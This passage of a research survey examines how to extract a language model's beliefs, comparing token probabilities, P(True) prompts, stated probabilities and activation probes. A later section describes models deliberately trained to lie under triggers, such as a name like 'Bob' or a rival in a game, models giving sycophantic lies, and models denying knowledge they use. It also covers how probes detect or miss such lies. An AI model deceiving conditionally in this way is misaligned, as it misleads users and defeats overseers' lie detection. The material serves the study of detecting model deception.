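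| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Scores with a fitted cutoff, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Ranking by scores | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Ranking by probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Most of what the probe detected was already in the output. Four worked examples raised the accuracy of the smallest model's written answers to 81.4%, mostly by moving its scores towards the cutoff. The 8B model's problem was instead missing answers, which caused almost all of its drop in accuracy. Of its replies, 113 contained neither "yes" nor "no", and it was right in 93.7% of the others.

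A cutoff cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because moving the cutoff never changes the order of the answers. The difference between the tasks probably matters more. The prompt contained everything the model needed to judge a conclusion, while the questions about spouses and record labels required it to recall obscure facts.

The letters in the P(True) prompt may also have contributed to the 40% gap. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's ranking score fell as low as 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. Repeating the P(True) test with words instead of letters would show whether the format causes part of the gap.

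### Saying an answer and thinking it probable

Even a perfect model might not have token probabilities that match its degrees of belief. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. The model's best output depends on its task:

| Task | Ideal output | Probability of writing "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a text about a toss | whatever people tend to write | perhaps 75% |
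| Predict a toss | "heads" every time | 100% |
| State the chance of heads | "60%" | does not apply |

The 75% is invented, but real people may also mention heads more often than the coin produces it. In the second task, a model that always says "heads" is right 60% of the time. If it said "heads" in 60% of its replies, it would be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that thinks heads is only somewhat more likely than tails therefore does best by giving the word "heads" a probability of 100%.

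Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers who want to know how likely a model considers something should ask it to state a probability. They also question Hu and Levy's comparison of direct probabilities with prompted answers. If "are" is the most common word after "The keys to the cabinet", a model continuing the text should write it about as often as people do, but a model asked for the most likely word should choose it almost every time. So the two probabilities should differ even in a model that does both tasks perfectly. This is a fair criticism of treating any difference as a fault, but it does not explain why the prompted answers were also less accurate.

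The argument is weaker against rankings. In the prediction task, "heads" still ranks above "tails", so scoring the candidates identifies the answer the model believes is more likely. Rankings can fail when a model continues ordinary text, because people leave out what is obvious. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom say that a banana is yellow.

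Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance are not right 70% of the time, though they cite a study in which stated probabilities did better than token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried stated scores in early tests and dropped them because they worked much worse than P(True). These findings are compatible because calibration is different from ranking right answers above wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and always says "70%", it is perfectly calibrated, but you can't use its stated probabilities to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

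It is also unclear how much a model can report about itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour predicted it better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey contrasts this with Song and colleagues' finding that models show no special access to their own probabilities when they judge grammar.

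### What probabilities contain that answers do not

Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, that probabilities contain knowledge a model cannot put into words. They define "explicit knowledge" as information one can get quickly and reliably by sampling answers, and "implicit knowledge" as whatever any algorithm can work out from the model's probabilities within a fixed amount of computation. Sampling is one such algorithm, so implicit knowledge includes all explicit knowledge.

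Implicit knowledge, which is read from token probabilities, also includes more than the knowledge expressed in generated text. For example, a program can directly calculate the probability a model assigns to a given sentence, but the model generally cannot report it. Implicit knowledge is also well defined for base models, which may not answer questions at all, and it does not depend on the decoding settings.

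One of their methods tests a statement by comparing its probability after two openings:

score = log P(statement | "The following statement is true:") − log P(statement | "The following statement is false:")

If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has a logprob of −12 after the first opening and −14 after the second, its score is the difference, +2, which counts as "true". The same sentence about Sydney, with logprobs of −15 and −14, would score −1, which counts as "false". The effect of rare words largely cancels out, as it does for the adjectives in the dialect study. Hongler and colleagues suggest averaging over several phrasings. The method works only if the model responds properly to the word "false", and BERT's prediction of "fly" after "Birds cannot" shows that this needs checking.

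P(True) also compares probabilities, and it ranked answers better than the string probability did, which lends some support to their view. But "any algorithm" is too broad for a definition of what the model knows, because a program could ignore the model's probabilities and look up capitals in its own table. Any elaborate method of this kind therefore needs the same controls as a trained probe, to show that the knowledge comes from the model.

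### Models trained to answer falsely

If a model has learned to give false answers in some situations, scoring and sampling can both record those answers as its beliefs. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so a model asked whether 32 + 45 = 87 should say "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

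The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, then tested them on prompts with Bob. They reported the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour that a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's score − untruthful score) ÷ (truthful score − untruthful score)

The best method recovered 89%. When training used only easy questions and the test only hard ones, the three scores were about 0.79, 0.53 and 0.87, and the share recovered was 75%. The activations therefore still largely contained the correct answers when the model gave Bob's. The choice of layer mattered, because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false output instead.

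*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can fail badly on a kind of conversation it wasn't trained on. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival. For one Gemma 2 9B model, a probe trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival, where 0.5 is chance, so its rankings were almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

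With an ally, the true number and the number the model should say are always the same, so the probe could have learned to track either one from the training examples. A researcher who used only the first probe might have concluded that the model had lost the true number. The second probe shows that the number was still in the model, though the probe may have found only a copy of what the prompt said.

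Larger models have similar problems. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one type of true and false statement worked on other types but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which are false statements that users want to hear. A probe trained on all the types did well on all of them.

In 2025, another group trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it, and could often recover the information.

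### What this means for scoring and sampling

Scoring an answer and counting it in samples both depend on how likely the model is to write it, so they are not independent tests of belief. If the two agree, the extraction rule has probably worked, but the model may still know a better answer. For example, both methods would give the false answer with one of the "Bob" models.

Asking the model to check an answer provides some separate evidence, as long as the researcher also has it check the alternatives. Gemma's P(True) is 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", so the high score for "Volvo Buses" doesn't show that Gemma knows the answer.

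A stable belief should also stay the same when the model's role changes. A model in the role of "Bob" could give the same false answer 1,000 times, then give the correct one when the name changes to "Alice". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) deals with this by defining a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The paper checks for consistency by sampling five answers at a temperature of 1.

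Five matching answers are weak evidence that a model would always give that answer. A model that gives an answer 80% of the time has a 33% chance of giving it five times in a row (0.8⁵). It would take 14 matching answers to bring that chance below 5%.
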